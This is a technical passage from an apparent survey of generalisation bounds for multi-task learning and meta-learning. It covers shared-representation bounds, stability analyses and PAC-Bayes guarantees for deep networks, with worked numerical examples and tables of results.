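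The theorem assumes that tasks are i.i.d. draws, which experiments can easily violate. In one experiment on handwritten characters, the training tasks were to distinguish the two characters in each of the 190 possible pairs from a set of 20. Each character appeared in 19 tasks, with the same images every time, so the tasks were far from i.i.d., and setting $T=190$ in the transfer bound would overstate the evidence.

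### The general theorem

*The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning* extends these results to almost any representation and head. The loss again lies between 0 and 1 and changes by no more than the prediction does. Each head in $\mathcal G$ is $L$-Lipschitz, so its outputs for two feature vectors differ by at most $L$ times the distance between them.

On the training inputs $\bar X$, a representation $h$ produces a list $h(\bar X)$ of $knT$ feature values. Write $\|h(\bar X)\|$ for the length of this list as a vector and $G(\mathcal H(\bar X))$ for the Gaussian average of all the lists that $\mathcal H$ can produce. The richness of the heads enters through

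$$\kappa=\sup_{y\ne y'}\frac{1}{\|y-y'\|}\;\mathbb E\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\sum_{i=1}^n\gamma_i\big(g(y_i)-g(y_i')\big),$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are lists of $n$ feature vectors. It measures how well differences between a head's outputs can follow noise, relative to the differences between the features. Let $\kappa_0$ be the corresponding quantity for the outputs themselves, with $\sum_i\gamma_i g(y_i)$ as the sum and $\|y\|$ as the divisor. For linear heads with weights of length at most $B$, both are at most $B$, however large $n$ is.

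For multi-task learning, assume that $\mathcal H$ contains the zero map and that every head maps zero to zero, which only simplifies the formula. For any $T$ tasks, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the average risk of the learned predictors exceeds the lowest average risk that $\mathcal H$ and $\mathcal G$ allow by at most

$$\frac{c_1L\,G(\mathcal H(\bar X))}{nT}+\frac{c_2\,\kappa\,\sup_h\|h(\bar X)\|}{n\sqrt T}+\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{nT}}.$$

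The numbers $c_1$ and $c_2$ are universal constants, for which the theorem gives no values.

For learning to learn, with i.i.d. tasks from $Q$ and $m=n$, the excess transfer risk of $\hat h$ is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\pi}\,L\,G(\mathcal H(\bar X))}{T\sqrt n}+\sqrt{2\pi}\,\kappa_0\sup_h\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb E\|h(X)\|^2}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{T}},$$

where $X$ is a random input from a random task. A variant replaces the expectation with feature values on the training inputs, so that users can compute it from their data. Its last term is $5\sqrt{\ln(8/\delta)/T}$.

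In both bounds, the term with $G(\mathcal H(\bar X))$ accounts for the error from choosing the representation, the term with $\kappa$ or $\kappa_0$ accounts for the error from fitting the heads, and the remaining term depends on the confidence level. For many classes, including deep compositions of kernel machines, $G(\mathcal H(\bar X))$ is of order $\sqrt{nT}$. The representation term is then of order $1/\sqrt{nT}$ in multi-task learning but $1/\sqrt T$ in learning to learn. The head term is of order $1/\sqrt n$ in both, and it can be much smaller if each feature is close to zero on most inputs.

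### How the proof works

The proof of the learning-to-learn bound compares $\hat h$ with $h^*$, the representation with the lowest best-head risk. It writes the excess risk as a sum of four differences:

1. The transfer risk of $\hat h$ minus its training loss.
2. The training loss of $\hat h$ minus that of $h^*$. This is never positive, because $\hat h$ minimises the training loss.
3. The training loss of $h^*$ minus its expected value. Since $h^*$ does not depend on the data, Hoeffding's inequality for $T$ independent numbers controls this difference.
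4. The expected training loss of $h^*$ minus its best-head risk. This is never positive either, since $L_n(h)\le R^*_Q(h)$ for every $h$.

The proof still has to bound the gap between the transfer risk and the training loss of $\hat h$. This gap is the sum of a within-task part, $R_{Q,n}(h)-L_n(h)$, and a task-level part, $L_n(h)-\hat L(h)$, and the proof bounds each for all $h$ at once. For the within-task part, the Gaussian average of the heads on $n$ feature vectors is at most $\kappa_0$ times the length of the feature list, which gives the head term. This step requires the examples within a task to be independent.

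For the task-level part, each training task contributes one number, the lowest loss $\hat\ell_t(h)$ that any head achieves on its sample. Applying the standard theorem to these $T$ numbers requires the Gaussian average of the set of lists $(\hat\ell_1(h),\dots,\hat\ell_T(h))$, which is awkward to calculate directly because of the minimisation over heads. Slepian's inequality, from 1962, avoids the direct calculation by comparing two families of centred Gaussian variables with the same index set. If the mean squared difference between any two variables in the first family is no larger than that between the corresponding two in the second, then the expected maximum of the first family is no larger than that of the second.

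Here the index is the representation, and the two families are

$$\Omega_h=\sum_t\gamma_t\,\hat\ell_t(h),\qquad \Xi_h=\frac{L}{\sqrt n}\sum_{j,t,i}\gamma_{jti}\,h_j(x_{ti}).$$

If we replace $h$ with $h'$, the lowest loss on a sample changes by no more than the loss of some single head does. That loss is an average over $n$ examples, and on each example it changes by at most $L$ times the change in the features. Squaring and summing gives

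$$\mathbb E(\Omega_h-\Omega_{h'})^2\le\frac{L^2}{n}\sum_{j,t,i}\big(h_j(x_{ti})-h'_j(x_{ti})\big)^2=\mathbb E(\Xi_h-\Xi_{h'})^2.$$

The Gaussian average of the losses is therefore at most $L\,G(\mathcal H(\bar X))/\sqrt n$. Multiplying by $\sqrt{2\pi}/T$ gives the representation term. This argument treats each task's whole sample as one draw, so it requires the tasks to be independent but does not use independence among the examples within a task.

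The multi-task bound needs a different tool, because it controls the representation and all $T$ heads together. The relevant set contains the lists of predictions $g_t(h(x_{ti}))$, in which both the inner and the outer function depend on the data. Slepian's inequality handles a fixed outer function. Maurer proved the chain rule for the case where the outer function also varies. For a set $Y$ of diameter $D(Y)$, a class $F$ of functions on it with Lipschitz constant at most $L(F)$, and any point $y_0$ in $Y$,

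$$G(F(Y))\le C_1L(F)\,G(Y)+C_2D(Y)\,R(F)+G(F(y_0)).$$

$R(F)$ has the same form as $\kappa$, with $F$ in place of the heads. In the bound, the Gaussian average of the inner class is multiplied by a Lipschitz constant, and $R(F)$ is multiplied by a diameter. In the multi-task problem, $Y$ is the set of feature lists and $F$ applies a separate head to each task. Since there are $T$ heads, $R(F)$ is at most $\sqrt T\,\kappa$. The diameter is at most $2\sup_h\|h(\bar X)\|$, and choosing $y_0=0$ removes the last term. Dividing by $nT$ gives the multi-task bound.

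The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ are large because the proof uses Michel Talagrand's majorizing measure theorem, a result on the maxima of Gaussian processes. Maurer called the large constants a major shortcoming and described the chain rule as preliminary. The learning-to-learn bound does not use the chain rule and has small, explicit constants.

*On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (2020) made the tool easier to use with another chain rule for Gaussian averages, which lets an author insert existing bounds for the features and the heads separately. Chu and Raginsky (2023), in *A Chain Rule for the Expected Suprema of Bernoulli Processes*, proved a chain rule for Rademacher averages, which had none in 2016. Converting from one average to the other would have added a logarithmic factor, which they avoided by using a recent theorem by Witold Bednorz and Rafał Latała.

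### When sharing beats separate learning

In the linear case, the representation projects each input onto $k$ orthonormal directions, and each head is a linear function with weights of length at most $B$. Let $C$ be the matrix of average products of input coordinates over a random task, and $\hat C$ the same matrix for the training inputs. The trace $\|\hat C\|_1$ is the average squared length of the inputs, and the largest eigenvalue $\|C\|_\infty$ is the average squared projection on the strongest direction. The excess transfer risk is then at most

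$$\sqrt{2\pi}\,B\left(k\sqrt{\frac{\|\hat C\|_1}{T}}+\sqrt{\frac{k\|C\|_\infty}{n}}\right)+\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{T}}.$$

If the 3,550 writers of FEMNIST each supplied 227 images, rescaled to length at most 1, then with $k=5$, $B=1$ and $\delta=0.05$ the three terms are 0.21, 0.37 and 0.10 in the worst case, for a total of 0.68. If no direction carries more than a tenth of the squared length, the head term falls from 0.37 to 0.12 and the total to 0.43. These guarantees are still weak, but Baxter's theorem cannot give a bound below 1.17 for the same number of writers.

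The ratio $\|C\|_1/\|C\|_\infty$ measures the effective dimension of the inputs, and it equals $d$ when they are spread evenly over a sphere. In that case, with very many tasks, the bound is about $B\sqrt{k/(dn)}$, up to a constant, compared with $B/\sqrt n$ for learning each task alone. If the data occupy only about $k$ dimensions, sharing features does not improve the bound.

This comparison seems to say that a high input dimension helps, but $B$ usually has to grow with $d$. Maurer and colleagues show this with noiseless classification on the unit sphere. Each task labels an input by the side of a plane through the origin on which it lies, and the vectors that define these planes all lie in one unknown $k$-dimensional subspace. A typical input is only about $1/\sqrt d$ from such a plane, so the weights need a length proportional to $\sqrt d$ to give confident predictions. Choosing the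 best length gives an expected error on new tasks of at most

$$\sqrt{2\sqrt{2\pi}\left(k\sqrt{\frac dT}+\sqrt{\frac kn}\right)}+\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{T}}.$$

The minimisation requires a leading 2 under the root, which the published formula omits. The dimension matters again, since $T$ must be much larger than $k^2d$, while Baxter's weight count for the same features is only $kd$. The result therefore improves on Baxter's when modest weights are enough or when the data concentrate in a few directions, but not in this case.

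Separate learning has a hard limit in this problem. Any algorithm that does not favour a particular coordinate system, which includes all kernel methods, has an error of at least

$$\frac1\pi\left(\sqrt{\frac{d-n}{d}}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{d}}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$ if $n<d$. With $d=100{,}000$, $n=20{,}000$ and $\delta=0.0001$, this is 0.28. For $k=2$, the upper bound for shared features falls below that value at about 12 billion tasks.

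In simulations, the advantage appeared at a scale many orders of magnitude smaller than the theory predicted. The simulations used 50 input dimensions, two or five shared features, and at most 150 tasks with at most 150 examples each. Learned features beat separate learning on 50 new tasks over a region of $T$ and $n$ with much the same shape as the predicted one. In similar experiments, allowing five features when two were enough did little harm, but allowing only two when the tasks needed five made performance much worse.

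### Why neither tasks nor examples can replace the other

Section 1's environment, where each task repeats one example, shows that $n$ can be irrelevant. The $1/\sqrt T$ term can also persist when every task has varied examples and is perfectly known. Suppose each input consists of two random signs, and the representation may keep only one of them. The label is the first sign in 55% of tasks and the second in the other 45%. Keeping the first gives a best-head risk lower by 0.05, because a head that receives the wrong sign can only guess. With 100 training tasks, choosing the sign that matches the label in most of them gives the wrong one about one time in six, even with unlimited examples per task. Detecting a smaller imbalance $\eta$ takes on the order of $1/\eta^2$ tasks, so an excess risk of order $1/\sqrt T$ is unavoidable in general.

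The term in $n$ has two sources, which the theorem merges by setting $m=n$. First, a new task's head must be learned from its $m$ examples, however many old tasks there are. Second, the training loss underestimates the true loss when the old tasks have few examples, as in the coin-toss example of the previous section. Treating the two sources separately would give terms of order $1/\sqrt m$ and $1/\sqrt n$, respectively.

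*On the Theory of Transfer Learning* makes stronger assumptions. It replaces random draws of tasks with task diversity, which means that the training tasks together cover every direction of the shared representation. The error then decreases as the total number of training examples, $nT$, grows. The example with two signs does not meet these assumptions, because no single representation suits all its tasks.

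### Faster rates and later extensions

The $1/\sqrt n$ rates hold whatever the best achievable loss is. A loss between 0 and 1 with a small mean also has a small variance, so its sample average is closer to its mean than Hoeffding's inequality guarantees. Bounds that use this fact are called optimistic. For a head class of complexity $c$ and a best achievable loss $\ell^*$, they typically have the form $\sqrt{\ell^*c/m}+c/m$, up to constants and logarithms. With $c/m=0.01$, this is 0.06 for $\ell^*=0.25$ and 0.01 for $\ell^*=0$.

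*Optimistic Rates for Multi-Task Representation Learning* (Watkins, Ullah and colleagues, 2023) proves optimistic rates for the training tasks and for transfer to a new task through a shared representation. The excess risk on the new task moves between order $m^{-1/2}$ and order $m^{-1}$, depending on how difficult the task is. The proof uses a new chain rule for local Rademacher averages, which measure only the part of a class whose predictors have a small loss. The transfer result assumes task diversity, so it does not settle how fast the error can fall when tasks are only assumed to be random draws.

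For linear features, *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (2025) gives a total requirement of about $(kT+dk^3)/\varepsilon^2$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, when a common representation fits every task exactly. Dividing by $T$ gives $(k+dk^3/T)/\varepsilon^2$ per task, which has the form of Baxter's $a+b/T$ law but with a larger term for learning the features.

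In *Distribution-dependent Generalization Bounds for Tuning Linear Regression Across Tasks*, Balcan, Goyal and Sharma (2025) let the tasks share only one or two numbers, the strengths of the penalties on large weights in a regression. They found that the 2016 proof technique gives looser bounds for this problem, and instead split the error into a part from finitely many validation examples and a part from finitely many tasks. For well-behaved inputs, and with $n$ somewhat larger than $d$, their bound is about $1/\sqrt{nT}+\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/T}$. The earlier bound of about $\sqrt{d/T}$ is the best possible for worst-case distributions. It also allows dependent examples within each task, whereas Balcan and colleagues assume that these examples are i.i.d., so part of the improvement comes from a stronger assumption.

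Chemlal, Germain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Learning of Conditional Mean Operators*, extend the shared-feature idea to whole conditional distributions. Their tasks share one set of features for the inputs and another for the outputs, and each task has its own small matrix linking the two. For a new task, the method keeps both sets fixed and computes the matrix in closed form. One application is to physical systems that evolve in time, where the conditional distribution describes the future state given the present one.

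## 2014 to 2026: bounds for particular learning algorithms

The bounds in the previous sections hold for every predictor in a class at once, so they apply whatever the search method. But they must also cover the worst predictor in the class. A neural network with many more weights than training examples can often fit random labels, so its class contains predictors that have no training error but do no better than chance on new data.

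Zakerinia, Ghobadi and Lampert (2025), in *From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning*, point out that if each task has its own network with $D$ weights and $n$ training examples, classical theory gives a generalisation gap of order $\sqrt{D/n}$. They train a vision transformer with 5.5 million weights on tasks of 1,250 images each, for which this expression is about 67, far above the maximum possible error of 1.

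A bound for a particular algorithm can ignore the predictors that the algorithm would never return. Such bounds depend on how much the output changes when the data change, how far the output lies from a guess made in advance, or how much information the output carries about the data.

### Stability

An algorithm is $\beta$-uniformly stable if replacing any one of its $n$ training examples changes its loss on any example by at most $\beta$. Such an algorithm cannot do much better on a training example than on a fresh one, because it would have returned nearly the same predictor without that example. Its expected risk is therefore at most its expected training loss plus $\beta$. The definition allows any form of predictor. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) presents stability as a technique that can work where class-wide bounds do not.

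A penalty on the distance from a starting point $w$ makes an algorithm stable. Let the algorithm return

$$u(w,S)=\arg\min_u\Big\{\hat R_S(u)+\frac\lambda2\|u-w\|^2\Big\},$$

where $u$ stands for the predictor's parameters. Suppose the loss is convex and changes at most $G$ times as fast as the parameters. Swapping one example then changes the slope of the objective by at most $2G/n$, and the penalty prevents the minimiser from moving by more than $2G/(\lambda n)$. The loss on any example changes by at most $2G^2/(\lambda n)$.

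In meta-learning, the old tasks supply $w$. Maurer proved the first stability bound for this setting in 2005, using two conditions. Replacing one example of a new task changes the loss by at most $\beta$, and replacing the entire sample of one training task changes the loss on any sample by at most $\beta'$. Wang and Arora, in *On the Stability and Generalization of Meta-Learning* (2024), restate the result. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the transfer risk exceeds the training loss by at most a constant times

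$$(T\beta'+1)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{T}}+\beta.$$

The first term shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ if $\beta'$ shrinks like $1/T$, but does not shrink if $\beta'$ shrinks only like $1/\sqrt T$. A sharper inequality from 2020 replaces it with $\beta'\ln T\ln(1/\delta)+\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/T}$, which goes to zero in both cases.

Wang and Arora combine the two conditions into one, uniform meta-stability, which limits the change in loss, $\bar\beta$, when one training task's sample and one example of the new task change at the same time. They apply it to a learner whose inner loop adapts $w$ to each task by gradient descent on the penalised objective above. The outer loop moves $w$ a fraction $\gamma\lambda$ of the way towards the average of the $T$ adapted models.

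Now imagine two runs of this learner that differ in one training task. The adapted models for that task differ by at most $2G/\lambda$, so each outer step pushes the two starting points apart by at most $2\gamma G/T$. If the loss is convex and smooth (its slope changes at a bounded rate) and the inner steps are small enough, no step amplifies an existing difference. After $s$ outer steps with $\gamma\le1/(\lambda s)$, the starting points differ by at most $2G/(\lambda T)$. Adding the effect of one changed example in the new task gives

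$$\bar\beta=O\left(\frac{G^2}{\lambda}\Big(\frac1T+\frac1n\Big)\right).$$

The limit on $\gamma$ matters because, with a linear loss, shifting the starting point shifts the adapted model by the same distance. Nothing then brings the two runs closer together, so the distance between them can grow with every step.

Neural networks rarely have convex losses, so Wang and Arora also treat $\rho$-weakly convex losses, which become convex after adding $\frac\rho2\|u\|^2$. These include the losses of some overparameterised two-layer networks. For weakly convex losses, the bound requires $\lambda\ge2\rho$ and has an additional term $G^2\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$, where $\eta$ is the inner step size. With $K$ inner steps and $\eta=1/(\lambda K)$, this term is $G^2/(\lambda\sqrt K)$, so making it as small as the bound's $1/n$ term takes about $n^2$ inner steps.

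Wang and Arora use meta-stability to derive a high-probability bound on the gap in which $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(nT)}$ replaces Maurer's $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/T}$. This bound cannot hold in general. An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same predictor has $\bar\beta=0$. If that predictor is always right on half of all tasks and always wrong on the other half, its transfer risk is 0.5, but its average loss on 100 training tasks will typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.05, however many examples each task has. The proof treats the $nT$ training losses as independent, but losses from the same task share one draw from $Q$.

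Their bound of $\bar\beta$ on the average gap does not have this problem, because such fluctuations cancel on average. The average gap is thus of order $1/(\lambda T)+1/(\lambda n)$, and the gap in a single experiment can fluctuate around it by about $1/\sqrt T$. Wang and Arora also trained a small network to fit sine waves of random amplitude and phase. The gap on 1,000 new tasks fell as $T$ and $n$ grew, at roughly the predicted rate.

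A strong penalty makes the learner stable but limits how far it can adapt. The bound on the excess transfer risk contains a term $\lambda\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the average squared distance between the learned starting point and the best parameters for each training task. Setting $\lambda=G/(\sigma\sqrt n)$ makes this term and $G^2/(\lambda n)$ both equal to $G\sigma/\sqrt n$. A few examples are therefore enough if the best models for different tasks lie close together.

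In a different paper with the same main title, *On the Stability and Generalization of Meta-Learning*, Ding et al. (2025) propose a simplified objective for the outer loop and report that it improves generalisation in experiments on real data.

### PAC-Bayes: one inequality used twice

PAC-Bayes bounds concern randomised predictors ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). The algorithm outputs a probability distribution $\rho$ over predictors, called the posterior, and draws a predictor from it for each prediction. The bound compares $\rho$ with a prior $\pi$, a distribution that someone fixes before seeing the data. Despite the names, Bayes' rule need not connect the two. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are:

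$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)=\mathbb E_{f\sim\rho}\ln\frac{\rho(f)}{\pi(f)}.$$

The divergence is zero if the distributions are equal, and large if $\rho$ favours predictors that are unlikely under $\pi$. If $\pi$ gives $M$ predictors equal probability and $\rho$ always picks the same one, the divergence is $\ln M$, which is the term for choosing among $M$ candidates in Section 1. If the prior $\pi$ instead gives that predictor a probability of one tenth, the divergence is $\ln 10\approx2.3$, however many other candidates there are. Meta-learning can try to learn such a prior from old tasks.

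Pentina and Lampert (2014), in *A PAC-Bayesian Bound for Lifelong Learning*, developed this idea into a bound for new tasks. Their main tool is an inequality about independent random quantities $X_1,\dots,X_N$. Let $a_i(f,X_i)$ be a loss that lies in an interval of length $r_i$, and let $\Delta(f)=\sum_i(\mathbb E[a_i(f,X_i)]-a_i(f,X_i))$ be the total amount by which the observed losses fall short of their expected values. The inequality follows in three steps:

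1. For a fixed $f$ and any $c>0$, Hoeffding's argument gives $\mathbb E[e^{c\Delta(f)}]\le e^{c^2\sum_i r_i^2/8}$. This step requires independence, because the expectation has to factor.
2. Since $\pi$ does not depend on the data, the same limit applies to the average over $f\sim\pi$. By Markov's inequality, $\mathbb E_{f\sim\pi}[e^{c\Delta(f)}]$ is at most $1/\delta$ times the limit, with probability at least $1-\delta$.
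3. For every distribution $\rho$, $c\,\mathbb E_{f\sim\rho}[\Delta(f)]\le\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\mathbb E_{f\sim\pi}[e^{c\Delta(f)}]$. This general fact about the KL divergence replaces $\pi$ with $\rho$.

The result is

$$\mathbb E_{f\sim\rho}[\Delta(f)]\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{c}+\frac c8\sum_i r_i^2,$$

which holds for all $\rho$ at once, so the algorithm can choose $\rho$ after seeing the data.

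To learn a prior, Pentina and Lampert start with a hyperprior $\Pi_0$, a distribution over priors that is fixed in advance. The algorithm uses the training tasks to turn it into a hyperposterior $\Pi_1$. For a new task, it draws a prior $\pi$ from $\Pi_1$, and a fixed learning rule combines $\pi$ with the task's sample to give a posterior. In the handwriting example, a posterior describes good readers for one writer, a prior describes likely readers for writers in general, and $\Pi_1$ contains what the algorithm has learned about writers in general.

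The first use of the inequality covers the step from the training tasks to new ones. The independent quantities are the $T$ tasks with their samples, each contributing $1/T$ of its posterior's true risk, and $c=\sqrt T$. The second covers the step from training examples to fresh ones. The independent quantities are the $nT$ examples, $f$ is a list containing a prior and one predictor per task, and $c=T\sqrt n$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the transfer risk exceeds the average training loss by at most

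$$\Big(\frac1{\sqrt T}+\frac1{T\sqrt n}\Big)\mathrm{KL}(\Pi_1\|\Pi_0)+\frac1{T\sqrt n}\sum_{t=1}^T\mathbb E_{\pi\sim\Pi_1}\mathrm{KL}(\rho_t\|\pi)$$

plus $\big(\tfrac18+\ln\tfrac2\delta\big)/\sqrt T+\big(\tfrac18+\tfrac1T\ln\tfrac2\delta\big)/\sqrt n$, where $\rho_t$ is the posterior for task $t$. The first use needs task-level independence and the second needs within-task independence. With endlessly many tasks, the cost of learning the prior disappears, but the average cost of learning each task from $n$ examples remains.

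Every term can be computed from the training data, so an algorithm can choose $\Pi_1$ by minimising the bound. For linear predictors with Gaussian priors, the algorithm learns a point towards which each task's regression shrinks its weights, much like the starting point $w$ above.

Amit and Meir (2018), in *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory*, kept the two steps but used a sharper inequality by David McAllester. For one task, McAllester's bound on the gap is

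$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}.$$

With a divergence of 100, 1,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, this is 0.23, while the earlier inequality with $c=\sqrt n$ gives 3.3. Applying McAllester's bound to each task separately, and then once more to the tasks, gives a gap of at most

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\Pi_1\|\Pi_0)+\mathbb E_{\pi\sim\Pi_1}\mathrm{KL}(\rho_t\|\pi)+\ln(2nT/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\Pi_1\|\Pi_0)+\ln(2T/\delta)}{2(T-1)}}.$$

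Amit and Meir used this expression as the training objective for neural networks with random weights, and found that the tighter form was critical for performance. One drawback of the expression is that each task's term contains the full penalty for learning the prior, divided only by $n$, although all the tasks share that prior.

### Learning the learning algorithm

Zakerinia, Behjati and Lampert (2024), in *More Flexible PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning by Learning Learning Algorithms*, removed this drawback and a more basic limitation. The earlier bounds cover only methods that pass on knowledge through a prior over predictors, which excludes methods that learn a representation, an optimiser, or a network that outputs another network's weights. The paper instead puts distributions on learning algorithms. The set of algorithms may mix networks of different architectures, decision trees and support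 vector machines.

Let $\mathcal A_0$ be a distribution over algorithms, fixed in advance, and $\mathcal A_1$ the one that the meta-learner chooses. If all algorithms share a hyperprior, the gap is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal A_1\|\mathcal A_0)+\ln(4\sqrt T/\delta)}{2T}}+\mathbb E_{A\sim\mathcal A_1}\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\Pi_1\|\Pi_0)+\sum_t\mathbb E_{\pi\sim\Pi_1}\mathrm{KL}(\rho_t\|\pi)+\ln(8nT/\delta)+1}{2nT}},$$

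where $\Pi_1$ and $\rho_t$ may depend on $A$. Knowledge that affects what happens on a new task appears in the first term, so only more tasks can pay for it. The second term concerns only the training tasks, and all $nT$ examples share the cost of its prior.

The table below compares the three bounds for 1,000 tasks with 100 examples each and $\delta=0.05$. It assumes that each posterior has a KL divergence of 5 from the prior and that the hyperposterior has a KL divergence of 200 from the hyperprior. In the 2024 bound, the chosen distribution over algorithms also has a KL divergence of 200 from its reference.

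| Bound | Term for finitely many tasks | Term for finitely many examples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentina and Lampert (2014) | 6.45 | 0.53 | 6.98 |
| Amit and Meir (2018) | 0.32 | 1.05 | 1.38 |
| Zakerinia and colleagues (2024) | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Only the last total is below 1. *PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2026), for instance, extends the framework beyond ordinary prediction.

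### Fast rates and unequal samples

All the PAC-Bayes bounds so far shrink no faster than the square root of the sample size. When the training error is small, a fast-rate bound is much better. It limits the binary divergence between the training error $\hat R$ and the true error $R$,

$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat R|R)=\hat R\ln\frac{\hat R}{R}+(1-\hat R)\ln\frac{1-\hat R}{1-R},$$

and the user then solves for the largest possible $R$. Suppose the complexity divided by the number of examples is 0.02. With no training errors, the true error is then at most 2%, against 10% from the square-root form. With a training error of 25%, the two limits are 34% and 35%, so the advantage nearly vanishes.

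Until recently, fast rates for many tasks required the same number of examples from each. *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes* (Zakerinia and Lampert, 2025) shows why the usual proof fails when the numbers differ. The proof needs a finite limit on the average of $e^{cT\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R|R)}$, and a larger $c$ gives a faster rate. Suppose each prediction is wrong with a small probability $p$, and the smallest task has $n_{\min}$ examples. With probability $p^{\,n_{\min}}$, all the predictions for that task are wrong, which raises the average error over tasks to at least $1/T$. The exponential is then at least of order $p^{-c}$, so this case adds at least order $p^{\,n_{\min}-c}$ to its average. If $c>n_{\min}$, that contribution grows without limit as $p$ shrinks.

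The smallest task therefore dictates the rate. With 99 writers who supply 227 characters each and one who supplies five, the proof works as if everyone had supplied five. The square-root bounds depend on the harmonic mean of the sample sizes, which is 157 here. Zakerinia and Lampert avoid the problem by keeping a separate term for each task:

$$\sum_{t=1}^T n_t\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R_t|R_t)\le\mathrm{KL}(\Pi_1\|\Pi_0)+\sum_{t=1}^T\mathbb E_{\pi\sim\Pi_1}\mathrm{KL}(\rho_t\|\pi)+\ln\frac1\delta+\sum_{t=1}^T\ln(2\sqrt{n_t}).$$

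If one task's sample grows while everything else stays fixed, the guarantee for that task improves at the fast rate. This inequality covers only the training tasks, and Zakerinia and Lampert extend their results to new tasks separately.

When tasks have different sample sizes, we must also choose how to weight them in the average. A company with one model per customer may want to weight all customers equally, which corresponds to the transfer risk. If it mainly wants to make few mistakes in total, it should give more weight to customers with more data.

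### Guarantees for deep networks

The KL divergence adds up over the weights of a network. If a Gaussian posterior and a Gaussian prior have the same spread, and each weight's mean moves by a tenth of a standard deviation, each weight adds 0.005 to the divergence. For the transformer with 5.5 million weights, the total is about 27,700. With 1,250 examples, McAllester's bound on the gap is then 3.3.

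The 2025 paper by Zakerinia, Ghobadi and Lampert obtains the first bounds below 1 for deep multi-task networks by training them in a much smaller space. The weights of the network for task $t$ are

$$\theta_t=\theta_0+B\alpha_t,$$

where $\theta_0$ is a random starting point, $B$ is a matrix with $k$ columns that all tasks share, and $\alpha_t$ holds $k$ numbers for task $t$. Each column of $B$ comes from multiplying a fixed random matrix by $l$ learned numbers. The training therefore sets $kl+kT$ numbers in total, or $k+kl/T$ per task, which has the form of Baxter's $a+b/T$ law.

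For 30 tasks made by shuffling the pixels of MNIST handwritten digits, $k=10$ and $l=65$ were enough to reach 90% of the accuracy of ordinary training. With these values, 950 numbers describe 30 networks of 21,840 weights each. This is about 32 numbers per task, while separate training needed 400 per task to reach the same accuracy. The reduction was smallest when the tasks shared their images but had permuted labels, with 167 numbers per task instead of 300.

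The bound depends on the number of bits needed to write these numbers down. If $L_{\text{shared}}$ bits describe $B$ and $L_{\text{tasks}}$ bits describe all the $\alpha_t$ together, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_{\mathrm{avg}}\le\hat R_{\mathrm{avg}}+\sqrt{\frac{(L_{\text{shared}}+L_{\text{tasks}})\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2nT}}.$$

This amounts to a PAC-Bayes bound with a prior that halves the probability for each additional bit. Each learned parameter can take only a few values, which shortens the description. Encoding all tasks together shortens it further. For the 60 tasks of Folktables, a collection of tabular data, the 300 task-specific parameters take 1,124 bits together, or about 19 per task, compared with 43 per task if each task has its own code.

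The table gives upper limits on the error rate. The joint-training column uses the fast-rate version of the bound, and the last two columns are averages over ten runs.

| Data and network | Tasks × examples | Training tasks, separate training | Training tasks, joint training | New task, from scratch | New task, with learned $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, shuffled pixels, convolutional | 30 × 2,000 | 0.612 | 0.196 | 0.604 | 0.151 |
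| MNIST, permuted labels, convolutional | 30 × 2,000 | 0.576 | 0.350 | 0.581 | 0.497 |
| Folktables, fully connected | 60 × 900 | 0.566 | 0.388 | 0.548 | 0.401 |
| Products (text), fully connected | 60 × 2,000 | 0.332 | 0.203 | 0.261 | 0.161 |
| Split CIFAR-10 (photographs), convolutional | 100 × 453 | 0.874 | 0.527 | 0.871 | 0.580 |
| Split CIFAR-10, transformer | 30 × 1,248 | 0.660 | 0.280 | 0.700 | 0.283 |
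| Split CIFAR-100 (photographs), convolutional | 100 × 450 | 0.994 | 0.830 | 0.982 | 0.848 |
| Split CIFAR-100, transformer | 30 × 1,250 | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.911 | 0.606 |

A limit below 1 is not always useful. Folktables tasks have two classes, so random guessing gives an error of 0.5. The limit of 0.566 for separate training therefore doesn't show that the networks do better than random guessing, but the limit of 0.388 for joint training does.

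The columns for training tasks give multi-task guarantees, which need independence only within each task. The columns for a new task come from a single-task bound. Since $B$ does not depend on the new task's data, only the few numbers learned for that task add to the bound's complexity term. The new task need not come from the same distribution as the old ones, but one can compute the bound only after collecting the new task's examples and training on them. The bound does not limit the transfer risk.

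### Information between the output and the data

The mutual information $I(U;S)$ between an algorithm's output $U$ and its data $S$ measures how much seeing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of $U$ and $S$ and the distribution they would have if they were independent. It is zero if the algorithm ignores its data, and at most $\ln M$ if the output can take only $M$ values. It also equals the average KL divergence of a PAC-Bayes posterior from the best possible prior, which is the average of the posteriors over all possible data sets. That prior depends on the unknown distribution $Q$, so in general the mutual information cannot be computed from the training data.

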